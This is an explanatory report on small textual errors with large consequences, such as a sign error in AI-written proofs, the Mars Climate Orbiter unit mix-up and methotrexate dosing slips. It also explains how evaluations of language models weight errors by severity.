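# Errors That Are Small in the Text but Catastrophic in Their Consequences

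## What these errors are and why the size of an edit does not show its effect

Some errors change only one character, digit or word of a text but ruin whatever people then use it for. A proof has a plus sign where a minus belongs, a prescription has "daily" where the doctor meant "weekly", or an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to an altitude with one wrong digit. People made such mistakes long before computers wrote anything, but language models now produce technical text in bulk. Most measures of that text count a ruinous error the same as a harmless typo, so anyone who evaluates AI output has to decide whether those measures are good enough.

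On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an internal AI model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to the company's announcement, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two dependent papers used.

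A single wrong sign can invalidate a proof. Suppose a proof needs two contributions to cancel, and under the paper's own convention one is +1 and the other is −1, so the total is 0. If the paper mistakenly records the second as +1, the total becomes 2. Because the proof depends on the total being exactly zero, it fails, and later papers that start from its conclusion lose their support.

In this report, *edit size* is the number of characters or words that differ between the wrong text and the right one, and *consequence* is what happens if someone acts on the text as written. The wrong sign in this case had an edit size of one character, and its consequence was three lost papers.

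OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), lists patched proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one outdated citation. A patch to a proof can run to several paragraphs, so some of these edits were probably much larger than a changed sign, yet those papers were not withdrawn. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI corrects errors where it can and withdraws a paper where it can't, so a paper's fate depended on whether its errors could be repaired.

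None of this makes the release a failure. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call such withdrawals and repairs normal in frontier mathematics, and three manuscripts out of 722 is about 0.4%. But that figure counts papers rather than errors. The one sign error OpenAI reported invalidated three papers, and it would have invalidated more if other mathematicians had built on them before it was found.

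### A spacecraft and a prescription

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. The Los Angeles Times's *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* gives its cost as $125 million. On the way to Mars, the orbiter fired small thrusters, and each firing changed its path slightly. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which built the orbiter, supplied data on these firings. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, used the data to compute the orbiter's course.

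The data file's specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit of impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts), but the file held pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 10 pound-seconds delivered 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigation software read it as 10. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) reports that the software underestimated the effect of the firings on the trajectory by a factor of 4.45, and the navigators worked from an incorrect trajectory.

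The size of the edit is hard to determine because the file could be corrected in two ways. Every figure in it could be right in the unit its makers were using, so changing one word, the name of the unit, would make the file true. Making it meet the specification would require changing every number. The mistake is therefore one word or thousands of digits long, depending on the correction, but the loss of the spacecraft is the same under either measure.

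Other failures besides the unit error contributed to the loss. In a safety message on the mishap, NASA (2009) blamed a verification process that never confirmed that the navigation software met its requirements. Several anomalies during the flight hinted at the problem, but the team communicated poorly and did not understand the spacecraft's design well enough to recognize it. According to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews, the navigation team also lacked full information about how the orbiter pointed in space. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, regretted "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The consequences of a slip in a text depend partly on whether checks catch it before the text is acted on.

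Confusing daily and weekly doses of methotrexate is a recurring medical error of this kind. The drug treats inflammatory diseases such as arthritis and psoriasis, and some cancers. Patients with an inflammatory disease usually take it once a week. The words "daily" and "weekly" differ by four characters, but a patient who takes the weekly dose every day gets seven times the intended amount. The British government's safety notice *Methotrexate once weekly for autoimmune diseases* records that some overdoses have been fatal, with septic shock, kidney failure or aplastic anaemia (the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells).

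*EMA warns of dosing errors with methotrexate drugs*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the European review included a single company's safety report with 440 adverse reactions due to dosing errors. Without the number of prescriptions, this figure is evidence of harm but not of its rate. Australian coronial records include 22 deaths linked with methotrexate, and they document mistaken daily dosing in seven of those cases. The British notice lists errors at every step of treatment, including prescribing and dispensing. In Australia, the causes ranged from patients misunderstanding the schedule to pharmacists filling weekly pill organizers incorrectly.

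### How a slip does its damage

These cases went wrong in different ways, and it helps to sort slips by what they do to the reader's action.

| What slips | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A unit or decimal point | Multiplies a quantity | 5.0 mg copied as 50 mg |
| A sign or negation | Reverses it | "safe to mix" for "not safe to mix" |
| A frequency | Repeats it | "daily" for "weekly" |
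| A name | Redirects it | the right dose on the wrong patient's chart |
| A condition | Changes when it applies | "take with food" for "take with food if nauseous" |

These categories are rough and can overlap. Writing "daily" for "weekly", for example, repeats a dose and so multiplies the week's total by seven. Still, knowing the mechanism helps a checker decide where to look. When a slip multiplies a quantity, a factor of 1.01 rarely matters, and a factor of 1,000 often produces a number so absurd that somebody notices. A factor of 4.45 can be large enough to matter but small enough to miss. With a frequency slip, each single dose is correct, so a pharmacist who checks only the strength of the tablet finds nothing wrong. With a wrong name, the entire instruction may be correct but reach the wrong person, as when a controller uses one aircraft's call sign for another's. When a text omits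 a condition, its advice is still good for everybody except the people the condition protected.

The effect of a flipped sign depends heavily on its context. In a calculation, flipping the sign of a quantity changes the result by twice that quantity, so a flipped sign on a tiny correction does little. In a chain of logical steps, the effect of an error doesn't scale with its size in this way, because each step either follows or doesn't.

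These errors do harm when they affect a *critical detail*, which is a unit, sign, number, frequency, name, negation or condition whose change alters what a reader would do. "Weekly" is a critical detail on a methotrexate label, but almost certainly not in a sentence about how often a medical magazine comes out. A program that flagged every number and every "not" would therefore flag many details that nobody will act on, because finding the critical ones requires knowing what the text is for.

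### Why readers miss them

A typo such as "weekley" does no harm because the reader notices it and corrects it without thinking. "Daily" instead of "weekly" is harder to notice because it is correct English and ordinary medical language. For methotrexate, it may even be the right instruction, since RAPS notes that cancer patients may take the drug more often than once a week and at higher doses. A reader can't tell from the label alone whether "daily" is a mistake and has to know which disease the patient has.

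Good prose is poor protection against these errors, mainly because proofreading checks only spelling, grammar and sense. Catching a wrong frequency or unit requires comparing the text with something outside it, such as the patient's diagnosis or a file's specification, which most readers don't have in front of them.

Even specialists can mistake a wrong text for a right one, as happened in a review of AI mathematics. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined what reviewers had established about ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, two months before the larger release. An early audit had reported an apparent error in a proof about quantum parallel repetition, which concerns games that players play many times at once. The disputed lemma required that, given success in some of the rounds, the average probability of failing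 in the remaining rounds exceed a threshold. Failure was written as the symbol for success with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer worked from a condition about success.

Suppose the threshold is 10%. If players succeed in 95% of the remaining rounds, the real condition is false, because they fail only 5% of the time, but the altered one is true. At any success rate between 10% and 90%, both conditions hold, so someone who tested the formula on a few rates in that range would have seen no difference.

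The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and could even have supported a counterexample to it, but it did not apply to the formula in the manuscript. The lost bar had affected only the review, and the revised audit withdrew the objection after an inspection of the typeset source. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that reviewers should go back to the original source, especially when an objection depends on a sign, complement, index or hypothesis. The same risk applies to checking AI output, since the checker's copy can pick up the same kind of error as the output.

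### Expected loss

If edit size is no guide to consequence, something else has to say how bad a system's errors are. The standard quantity is *expected loss*: take each error that might occur, multiply its probability by its cost, and add up the results. With probabilities p and costs c,

expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + ...

Two hypothetical systems each produce 1,000 outputs, with at most one error per output. System A makes 100 errors, and each causes a loss of 1 (in any unit, such as dollars or minutes of someone's time). System B makes 20 errors. Nineteen cause a loss of 1, and one causes a loss of 1,000.

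A's loss is 100 × 1 = 100, or 0.1 per output. B's loss is 19 × 1 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,019, or about 1.02 per output. B's loss is about ten times A's, even though its *plain error rate*, the share of outputs that are wrong, is one-fifth of A's (2% against 10%).

The choice between the two systems does not depend much on the figure of 1,000. They are equally bad when 19 + c = 100, that is, when the one bad error is 81 times as bad as a minor one. Someone who cannot say whether a fatal overdose is a thousand or a million times worse than a misspelled street name can still be confident that it is more than 81 times worse, and that is enough to prefer A. If the bad error is a wrong figure in an internal memo, it may well be less than 81 times as bad, and then simply counting errors leads to the right choice.

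The probability is the less reliable number. If B makes its costly error independently in one output out of 1,000 on average, a test of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no such error. B would then make only minor errors in the test and look like much the better system, whatever formula the evaluator used, because weighting errors by cost has no effect on an error that isn't in the sample.

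### Four policies

Someone who has to choose between systems like A and B, or set a standard for them, has four broad options.

- Count all errors alike. B wins, 20 errors to 100. The evaluator needs no opinion about costs, only about what is wrong.
- Weight the errors by consequence. A wins, with a loss of 100 to 1,019. Somebody now has to put a number on each kind of error and defend it, although, as the break-even point shows, a rough number may do.
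- Fail any output that contains a critical error, whatever else is right with it. Such a rule is a *gate*. A has no failures and B has one in 1,000, so A wins again. A gate needs only a line between critical and not critical. The price is that it ignores everything on either side of the line: if B's critical error cost 50, B's total loss would be 69 and B would be the better system, but the gate would still prefer A.
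- Leave severity to checks outside the model. The evaluator picks the system with fewer errors and relies on something downstream to stop the dangerous ones: a pharmacist, a second reader, or, for mathematics, a machine-checked proof. If the check catches 95% of the costly errors, B's expected loss falls from 1,019 to 69, and B beats A. The check has to catch about 92% for that to happen, leaving aside what it costs to run.

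The European Medicines Agency took the last of these approaches with methotrexate. *PRAC recommends new measures to avoid dosing errors with methotrexate*, from the agency's safety committee, proposes restricting who may prescribe the drug, making the warnings on the packaging more prominent, and supplying the weekly tablets in blister packs that help patients keep to the schedule. Only the restriction on prescribers is aimed at the error of writing "daily" instead of "weekly"; the other two measures make it harder for a patient to act on that error. How much those two reduce expected loss depends on how many overdoses they stop. The Mars Climate Orbiter is a reason to measure that number before relying on it, because the mission also had a verification process, which failed to catch the wrong unit.

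## Whether a plain count of errors is enough

Weighting errors takes work because somebody has to grade each one. That work is worthwhile only if it could change what the evaluator does, so it makes sense to check first whether a plain count would lead to the same decision.

When the decision is a choice between two systems, a little algebra answers most of this. *Severity* is a grade for how bad an error is. (What it grades varies: in some of the studies below it is possible harm to a patient, in others mainly how false a statement is.) Suppose there are only two grades, minor and severe. A system makes e errors in total, s of them severe, and a severe error counts w times as much as a minor one. Its weighted total is then

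e + (w − 1)s

Say system 1 makes fewer errors than system 2 on the same test. If it also makes no more severe errors, its weighted total is lower whatever the weight, and the evaluator can stop there. Weighting can reverse the choice only if system 1 makes more severe errors, and then the choice flips at

w = 1 + (e₂ − e₁) / (s₁ − s₂)

For the two hypothetical systems, one with 20 errors including a ruinous one and the other with 100 minor ones, this gives a break-even point of 1 + 80/1 = 81, as before. An evaluator can therefore put off choosing weights, since a rough count of each system's severe errors shows whether the two orders disagree.

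### Two medical tests where the plain count mostly held up

In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave language models the hospital's printed instructions and had them answer simulated patients' questions about what to eat, drink and take before a colonoscopy. Medically trained raters checked 50 dialogues per model and called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly spoil the bowel preparation, break a medication or fasting rule, or get the procedure canceled.

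| Model | Errors | Harmful errors | Answers with an error | Answers with a harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 11 (65%) | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 30 (52%) | 21.9% | 12.7% |
| Mistral Large | 114 | 37 (32%) | 31.9% | 13.1% |

Of the four models, all since overtaken by newer ones, OpenAI's o3 had the highest proportion of harmful errors among its errors, twice that of Mistral Large. Kaumenova and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy and safety are different things. They are different, but this proportion is a poor guide to which model is safer. Patients are affected by how often answers are harmful, and o3 gave a harmful answer about a third as often as Mistral Large did. Fixing harmless errors first would raise the proportion that are harmful without making anybody worse off. A plain count of errors correctly ranks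 o3 as the safer of these two models, and no choice of weights would change that ranking.

The choice between o3 and GPT-4.1 is less clear. Per 1,000 answers, o3 gave 65 wrong ones, 43 of them harmful, and GPT-4.1 gave 92, 36 of them harmful. If the figures are accurate, o3 is the better choice unless a harmful error, such as one that leads to a canceled colonoscopy, is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a harmless one.

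The figures are too small for that, though. They come from 10 harmful answers by o3 and 9 by GPT-4.1, and with two fewer, o3 would have been ahead on both measures. Distinguishing a rate of 4.3% from one of 3.6% at the conventional standard (80% power at the 5% level) would take roughly 11,000 answers per model, and the raters had 969 for all four models together. The plain count may well mislead for a pair this close, but grading the answers in a test of this size doesn't settle the matter either.

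In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontics questions each. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, here meaning any unsupported content, even just a reference that a database search could not confirm. Only 65 (13.0%) contained something that could change a treatment decision, such as a detailed account of a nonexistent clinical protocol.

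| Model | Answers with any hallucination | Answers that could change treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

The two measures rank the models almost identically, although Allaf and Ozcan conclude from the same figures that the rankings differ. Only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places, and they differ by one answer in 100 on one measure and two in 100 on the other. Claude Opus 4.5 comes first on both, so a buyer who looked only at the plain rate would have picked the same model.

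What changes is how much the better model seems to be worth. Moving from Llama to Claude avoids 27 flawed answers per 100, but only 6 that could alter treatment. A clinic that has to pay extra for Claude, or wait longer for it, might decide differently on the smaller number. (In relative terms the gap doesn't shrink at all: Llama has 1.4 times Claude's rate on the plain measure and 1.6 times on the clinical one. But no two models differed significantly on the clinical measure after correction for multiple comparisons.)

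The plain rate was high mainly because of references. Llama gave 10.8 per answer, and searches found no record of nearly half of them, while Claude gave 3.0, and searches found no record of 16%. Another 78 answers counted as hallucinated only because a database request had failed, so nobody knew whether the reference existed. Leaving those out lowers the rate from 89.8% to 74.2%. The most common and easily detected kind of error can dominate a plain count, and here that kind gave little information about treatment.

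The 13% figure is also uncertain, because Allaf and Ozcan assigned whole categories of error to severity levels by rule and had no outside clinician grade the individual answers. Under the other definitions they tried, the share ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%. They had also planted an invented product, protocol or reference in 45 of the 100 questions, and 60 of the 65 consequential answers came from those questions, partly because the coding rules allowed little else. The result is therefore a better guide to how models handle false premises than to how they perform in ordinary use.

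### Equal error rates with different errors

A plain count of errors can't distinguish between two systems that tie on it. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) looked for such ties among 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Each model answered 10,000 factual questions in eight subjects, including law, finance and biology. *Model judges* (language models that grade other models' output) rated the severity of each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented) in half-point steps. Many questions were designed to elicit confident fabrications, so error rates were high, from 50% to 66%.

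To summarize each model's errors in one number, Wang borrowed a law from seismology. The Gutenberg–Richter relation describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get stronger. For errors, with N(m) as the number of errors of severity m or higher, it reads

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

Here a reflects how many errors there are overall, and b is the slope of the tail. If b is 1, each extra point of severity leaves a tenth as many errors. If b is 0.5, it leaves about a third. A low b therefore means that bad errors make up a relatively large part of the tail. The estimate comes from the average severity m̄ of all errors at or above some cutoff m₀:

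b = 0.434 / (m̄ − m₀ + 0.25)

The 0.434 is log₁₀ e, and the 0.25 is half of one grading step, which corrects for grades coming in steps. For example, with a cutoff of 2.5 and an average of 2.7, b is 0.434/0.45, or 0.96.

The 21 models form 210 pairs. Under what Wang calls human-consensus scoring, 85 of these pairs had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for the slope b that did not overlap. With the model judges' grades, the count was 31. The leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which were both wrong on 58.6% of questions but had slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors falls by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral, so DeepSeek looks much more dangerous.

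Wang estimates that both models make about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or higher per million questions. At 2.5 or higher, Ministral, whose tail is supposedly lighter, makes about 18,300, while DeepSeek makes about 11,000. The slopes are misleading because the method picks a separate severity cutoff for each model. In the results for all 10,000 questions, DeepSeek's slope starts at 0.5 and covers all 5,548 of its errors, while Ministral's starts at 2.5 and covers only its worst 231. Because the slopes describe different ranges of severity, someone choosing between these models would learn nothing useful from comparing them.

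Counting the severe errors directly works better. When Wang did this for models with similar error rates, 58 pairs differed significantly in their number of errors of severity 3 or higher. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-4-Maverick were wrong on 55.8% and 55.4% of the questions, but Gemma made 371 errors of severity 3 or higher, while Maverick made only 107 even with the threshold lowered to 2.5. Any weight above 1 clearly favors Maverick here, although the two models are nearly tied on a plain count. This is the study's best evidence for grading errors, and it doesn't need b.

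The reliability of those counts depends on the graders. Three human raters independently graded 519 answers. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 means that the grades differ only because the answers do), was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three. For the model judges, it was 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average. The judges also tended to overrate severity. A check of 340 answers that they had placed at severity 2 found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught everything a human expert considered severe, but the expert agreed with only about one in five of their ratings of 2.5 or higher.

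Harsh judges would not distort a comparison if they were equally harsh on every model. The share of overly harsh grades ranged from 15% to 55% across models, which seems wide enough to create some differences by itself, though Wang argues that the problem is not specific to particular models. The second judge also often failed to return a grade for several small models, and Gemma-3-4B is a small model.

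An easier approach would be to estimate severe errors from mild ones, the way seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate the frequency of large ones. Wang preregistered a test of this approach. He fitted the slope relating error counts to severity on easy questions, then used it to predict the number of errors of severity 3 or higher on hard questions. The predicted and observed counts had a rank correlation of 0.44, well below the 0.75 he had set as the threshold. Of the 21 predictions, 4 were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed count and the other 17 were too low. The slopes were about the same on easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every severity. The size of that increase couldn't be predicted from the easy questions, so evaluators have to test on hard questions to learn how many severe errors occur there.

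Other checks failed too. Wang reports that larger models have heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope among the 14 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every word). With a fixed cutoff of 1.5, however, the correlation is +0.84. He interprets the heavier tails as larger models making fewer small slips but a higher proportion of fabrications. That could be right, but a result that changes sign with the choice of cutoff is a weak basis for choosing a model. Merging the nine grades into five also changed the ranking by slope almost completely, leaving a correlation of 0.16 with the original.

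The scale grades how false or fabricated a claim is and only loosely accounts for its consequences. A wrong year for a major event gets a 2, a wrong central claim gets a 3, and an invented book gets a 4. A tenfold error in a dose is a wrong central claim, so it would probably rank as less serious than an invented book.

### Errors with no wrong word in them

A plain count also depends on what the evaluator treats as an error, and in medical advice the worst errors are often omissions. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured this with a benchmark they expanded in 2026. They started from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and changed details to conceal the patients' identities. Across these cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians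 rated every action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

In a comparison of 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, following the advice as given could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice. These are ratings of potential harm, since no patient received the advice.

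More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Suppose an answer recommends a sensible antibiotic but leaves out the test that would have revealed a dangerous cause. Every sentence in it can be true, so both a plain count and a weighted count of false statements would give it a perfect score. Comparing each detail with a source can catch a wrong sign or a wrong unit, but not a missing test. To catch the omission, a checker has to start with a list of what the answer should contain, and Wu and colleagues needed three physicians per case to draw up that list.

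Some of these omissions are debatable. Many involved counseling and follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question may not have expected. The automatic grader was also strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. But omissions were also the most common kind of error in the colonoscopy test, where models failed to mention that the patient needs a driver or that liquids are forbidden in the last two hours.

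For their main score, Wu and colleagues weight each action by the harm at stake: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. *Recall* is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes, *precision* is the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, and the final score, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical case with seven appropriate actions, one is of severe importance and has a weight of 24, two are moderate with a weight of 8 each, and four are mild with a weight of 1 each, for a total of 44. An answer that includes everything except the severe action has a plain recall of 86% (six of seven) but a weighted recall of 45% (20/44). Another answer that includes the severe action, both moderate ones and one mild one has a plain recall of 57% (four of seven) but a weighted recall of 93% (41/44).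 If neither answer recommends anything inappropriate, their weighted F1 scores are 0.63 and 0.96, so weighting reverses their ranking.

Wu and colleagues chose the weights by trying a grid of possible values and taking the lowest at which small changes barely affected the ranking of the systems, not by estimating how much worse severe harm is. This is a reasonable way to keep an arbitrary choice from deciding the outcome, but stable weights can still be wrong. And because the check compares each set of weights with its neighbors, it doesn't show how different the ranking would be without weights.

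The score can also penalize small but dangerous errors too lightly, because its weights apply to whole actions and not to the details within them. An answer that names the right drug with the wrong dose or duration gets half credit for that action. That may be fair if the course is a day too short, but it is far too generous for methotrexate taken daily instead of weekly, unless the case's list includes the wrong dose as a separate harmful action.

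An evaluator who uses a plain count of errors and relies on a human reader to catch the dangerous ones, including omissions, should allow for the reader also dropping good advice. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made, and they scored below the best models working alone. If they had adopted every recommendation the model gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model as they had used it.

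Automatic checks can be just as uneven. Kaumenova and colleagues had another model review each answer and replace those it judged wrong with advice to call the doctor. This filter removed 22 of Mistral Large's 33 harmful answers but only one of o3's ten. Afterward, 4.4% of Mistral Large's answers and 3.9% of o3's were harmful, so the difference between the two models had nearly disappeared. Part of the improvement is artificial, because the scoring did not penalize needless referrals to the doctor.

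### Whether the amount of changed text can replace a grade

Since grading is slow, a computer could instead measure how much of the text is wrong and use that as the weight. Evidence on whether this works comes from self-driving cars. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images and produces a planned path for the car and a sentence explaining it. They ran it on 1,996 real driving clips and on eight degraded versions of each, with noise, fog or altered brightness, which gave 15,968 comparisons between a clean run and a degraded one.

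The explanation changed in 5,443 of the cases. The two paths were 4.1 meters apart on average when it stayed the same and 21.8 meters apart when it changed. Whether the explanation changed had a correlation of 0.53 with the distance between the paths, but how much it changed was not informative. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured the overlap between the two explanations as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both. Among the changed explanations, the correlation between overlap and distance was −0.027, practically zero, so complete rewrites went with no larger deviations than partial edits.

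In a hypothetical example, the explanations "stop because the light is red" and "go because the light is red" share five of seven distinct words, an overlap of 71%, but call for opposite actions. "Halt at this signal" shares no words with the first explanation, although the car would do the same thing in both cases.

The study is only indirect evidence about errors in text that people act on. Nobody acted on the explanations, and the degraded images affected both the words and the path. It also covers only one model, and word overlap is a crude measure. A measure of meaning might distinguish a paraphrase from a reversal, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj did not test this. Still, the study counts against using edit size as a substitute for severity.

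Even an average measured in meters can hide severe failures. Among the runs with changed explanations, heavy noise and excess brightness produced similar average deviations, 23.3 and 21.0 meters. But 7.5% of the failures under heavy noise fell in the two worst groups, compared with 4.9% under excess brightness. Typical deviations in those groups were 76 meters or more. The data contain no collisions, so these groups serve as a proxy for danger.

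### When to start grading

A plain count ranks systems well when they differ more in how many errors they make than in how bad those errors are. In the colonoscopy test, the share of wrong answers varied fivefold between models, while the share of those wrong answers that were harmful varied only from 39% to 67%, so the count was bound to get the large differences right. In Wang's test, severity varied more than the error rate. The highest error rate was only 1.3 times the lowest, but errors with a severity of 3 or more made up 7.0% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 0.8% of Mistral-Small-24B's. Even if the judges' faults account for much of that ninefold difference, the plain error rate in that test is close to useless for finding the model with the fewest severe errors.

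Weighting errors can also add nothing. In a character-error study discussed under "Turning severity grades into a score", the normalized plain error rate did as well as the weighted one on whole texts.

A plain count of errors is harder to use for deciding whether a system is good enough than for choosing the better of two. An orthodontist who rejects any model with errors in 90% of its answers may be rejecting it for its bad references. A hospital that accepts o3 because 93.5% of its answers are correct has also accepted harmful advice in one answer out of 23. Both need to know how often consequential errors occur, which they can't work out from the total.

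Grading errors for harm adds little work to a plain count, because only the errors need grades. The raters had to check all 231 of o3's answers to produce the plain count, and grading for harm meant looking again at only 17 errors.

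## Choosing a scale of severity

Rechecking an error takes little work, but the grader has to know what the grade measures. People use "severity" for at least four things: how false a statement is, how important it is to the question, how hard the error is for a reader to notice and fix, and what happens if someone acts on it.

Scales of severity can rank the errors in a single answer differently. Suppose a patient who takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis asks a language model how long the drug takes to work, and the answer contains four errors.

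| Error | Falsity | Importance to the question | Difficulty of noticing and repairing it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a study that doesn't exist | Total | Low | High | Probably none |
| Says the drug works in "days" instead of "weeks" | Moderate | High | Moderate | The patient may give up too early |
| Spells the drug "methotrexaet" | Slight | Low | Low | None |
| Adds "take 10 mg daily" instead of "weekly" | One word in a true sentence | Low | High | A possibly fatal overdose |

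A grader who ranks these errors by how false they are would put the invented study first, and one who ranks them by importance to the question would put "days" first. Ranking them by consequence puts "daily" far ahead of the rest, although the patient never asked about the dose.

Each meaning of severity has its uses. An encyclopedia's editors may care most about how false a statement is, and a proofreader about errors that readers can't correct for themselves. Wang's scale mostly graded falsity, while Wu and colleagues graded possible harm. Grading one of these and drawing conclusions about another leads to mistakes. To estimate expected loss, an evaluator needs to know how much harm an error would do and how likely it is to go unnoticed.

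### Harm that happened and harm that could happen

Hospitals often grade medication errors by their outcome. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022), an American body, publishes an index with nine categories. It defines harm as pain, or as impairment of the body's structure or of physical, emotional or psychological function.

| Category | What happened |
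|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have led to an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or an intervention to prevent it |
| E | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that required intervention |
| F | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that required a hospital stay or a longer one |
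| G | The error may have contributed to permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed an intervention to stay alive, such as CPR |
| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death |

The letters are not quite a ranking. A patient who needs CPR and recovers completely is in category H, one step above a patient with permanent kidney damage in G, so replacing the letters with the numbers 1 to 9 would be a mistake. (Readers of older charts should also watch the colors. According to a note by NCC MERP (2022), the council's circular diagram showed category A in red and death in green until that year.)

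The same prescription for "methotrexate 10 mg daily" can receive almost any grade in this index. It is a B if the pharmacist corrects it, a C if the patient takes one extra tablet and comes to no harm, an F if the patient spends a week in the hospital, and an I if the patient dies. The index suits a hospital that wants to know how many patients its errors have hurt, but it is a poor way to compare two language models because the grade depends so much on the pharmacist. In an offline test nobody takes the drug, so no error could be graded as more severe than B, however dangerous it is.

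Researchers therefore often grade potential harm instead. *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections*, a study of children's prescriptions in Pakistan, applies the NCC MERP criteria to potential harm and reduces them to three levels. It classes errors as severe if they could cause serious harm, permanent damage or death. *Prescribing errors in children*, which compares errors before and after computerized prescribing was introduced, keeps the letter categories but merges E, F and H into "temporary harm". This simpler scale loses the important distinction between an error that calls for CPR and one that calls for a brief treatment.

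Other scales were designed from the start to rate potential harm. *Analysis of Dispensing Errors Made by First-Year Pharmacy Students* uses one with five levels, the Harm Associated with Medication Error Classification, to grade mistakes in a virtual dispensing exercise. Testing a language model is similar, because it also reveals real errors without involving real patients.

A recent scale for text written by language models also grades potential harm. Molecular tumor boards are groups of specialists who recommend cancer treatments based on the genetic changes in a patient's tumor. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, had models rewrite a German board's technical reports for patients, and defined three grades of error:

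- Minor errors are inaccuracies of terminology or style that have no bearing on safety.
- Major errors seriously impair a lay reader's understanding or distort a key medical fact, but are unlikely to cause direct harm.
- Critical errors put the patient at risk of harm, for example through a wrong instruction about therapy or a missing safety warning.

On this scale, one critical error makes the whole report invalid. Graders also record whether an error is a false statement, an omission, needless content or bad language, so an omission can be critical. An explanation the model adds to help the patient doesn't count as an error just because the board's report lacks it.

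Seven cancer specialists graded 50 reports by Llama 3.3 70B, two for each of 25 cases. The model wrote one from instructions alone and the other with expert-written examples as well. The examples made the reports more similar to expert-written ones on automatic measures, but the number with a critical error rose from 5 of 25 to 10 of 25. For one patient, the board had recommended assessment for a clinical trial, but the model recommended olaparib, a drug that appeared only in the example. With so few cases, the increase is not statistically significant, though copying from the examples is a plausible cause.

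The errors classed as "critical" varied in severity. The largest group was misjudgments about clinical relevance. Some reports omitted a referral to a trial or to genetic counseling, which could deprive a patient of an option. Others explained a genetic change that had no bearing on treatment, which is less obviously dangerous, but the gate rejects the report in both cases.

### How many minor errors a major one is worth

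Translators have long put numbers on such grades. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, evaluators mark each error in a translation and give it a type and a severity. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity as the error's effect on how usable the text is. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) give four severity levels with default weights in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*.

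| Level | Definition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or an error that isn't the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the content is for its purpose | 1 |
| Major | Seriously affects one of these, or hinders proper use of a product, because the meaning changes or the error is in a highly visible or important place | 5 |
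| Critical | Makes the entire content unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

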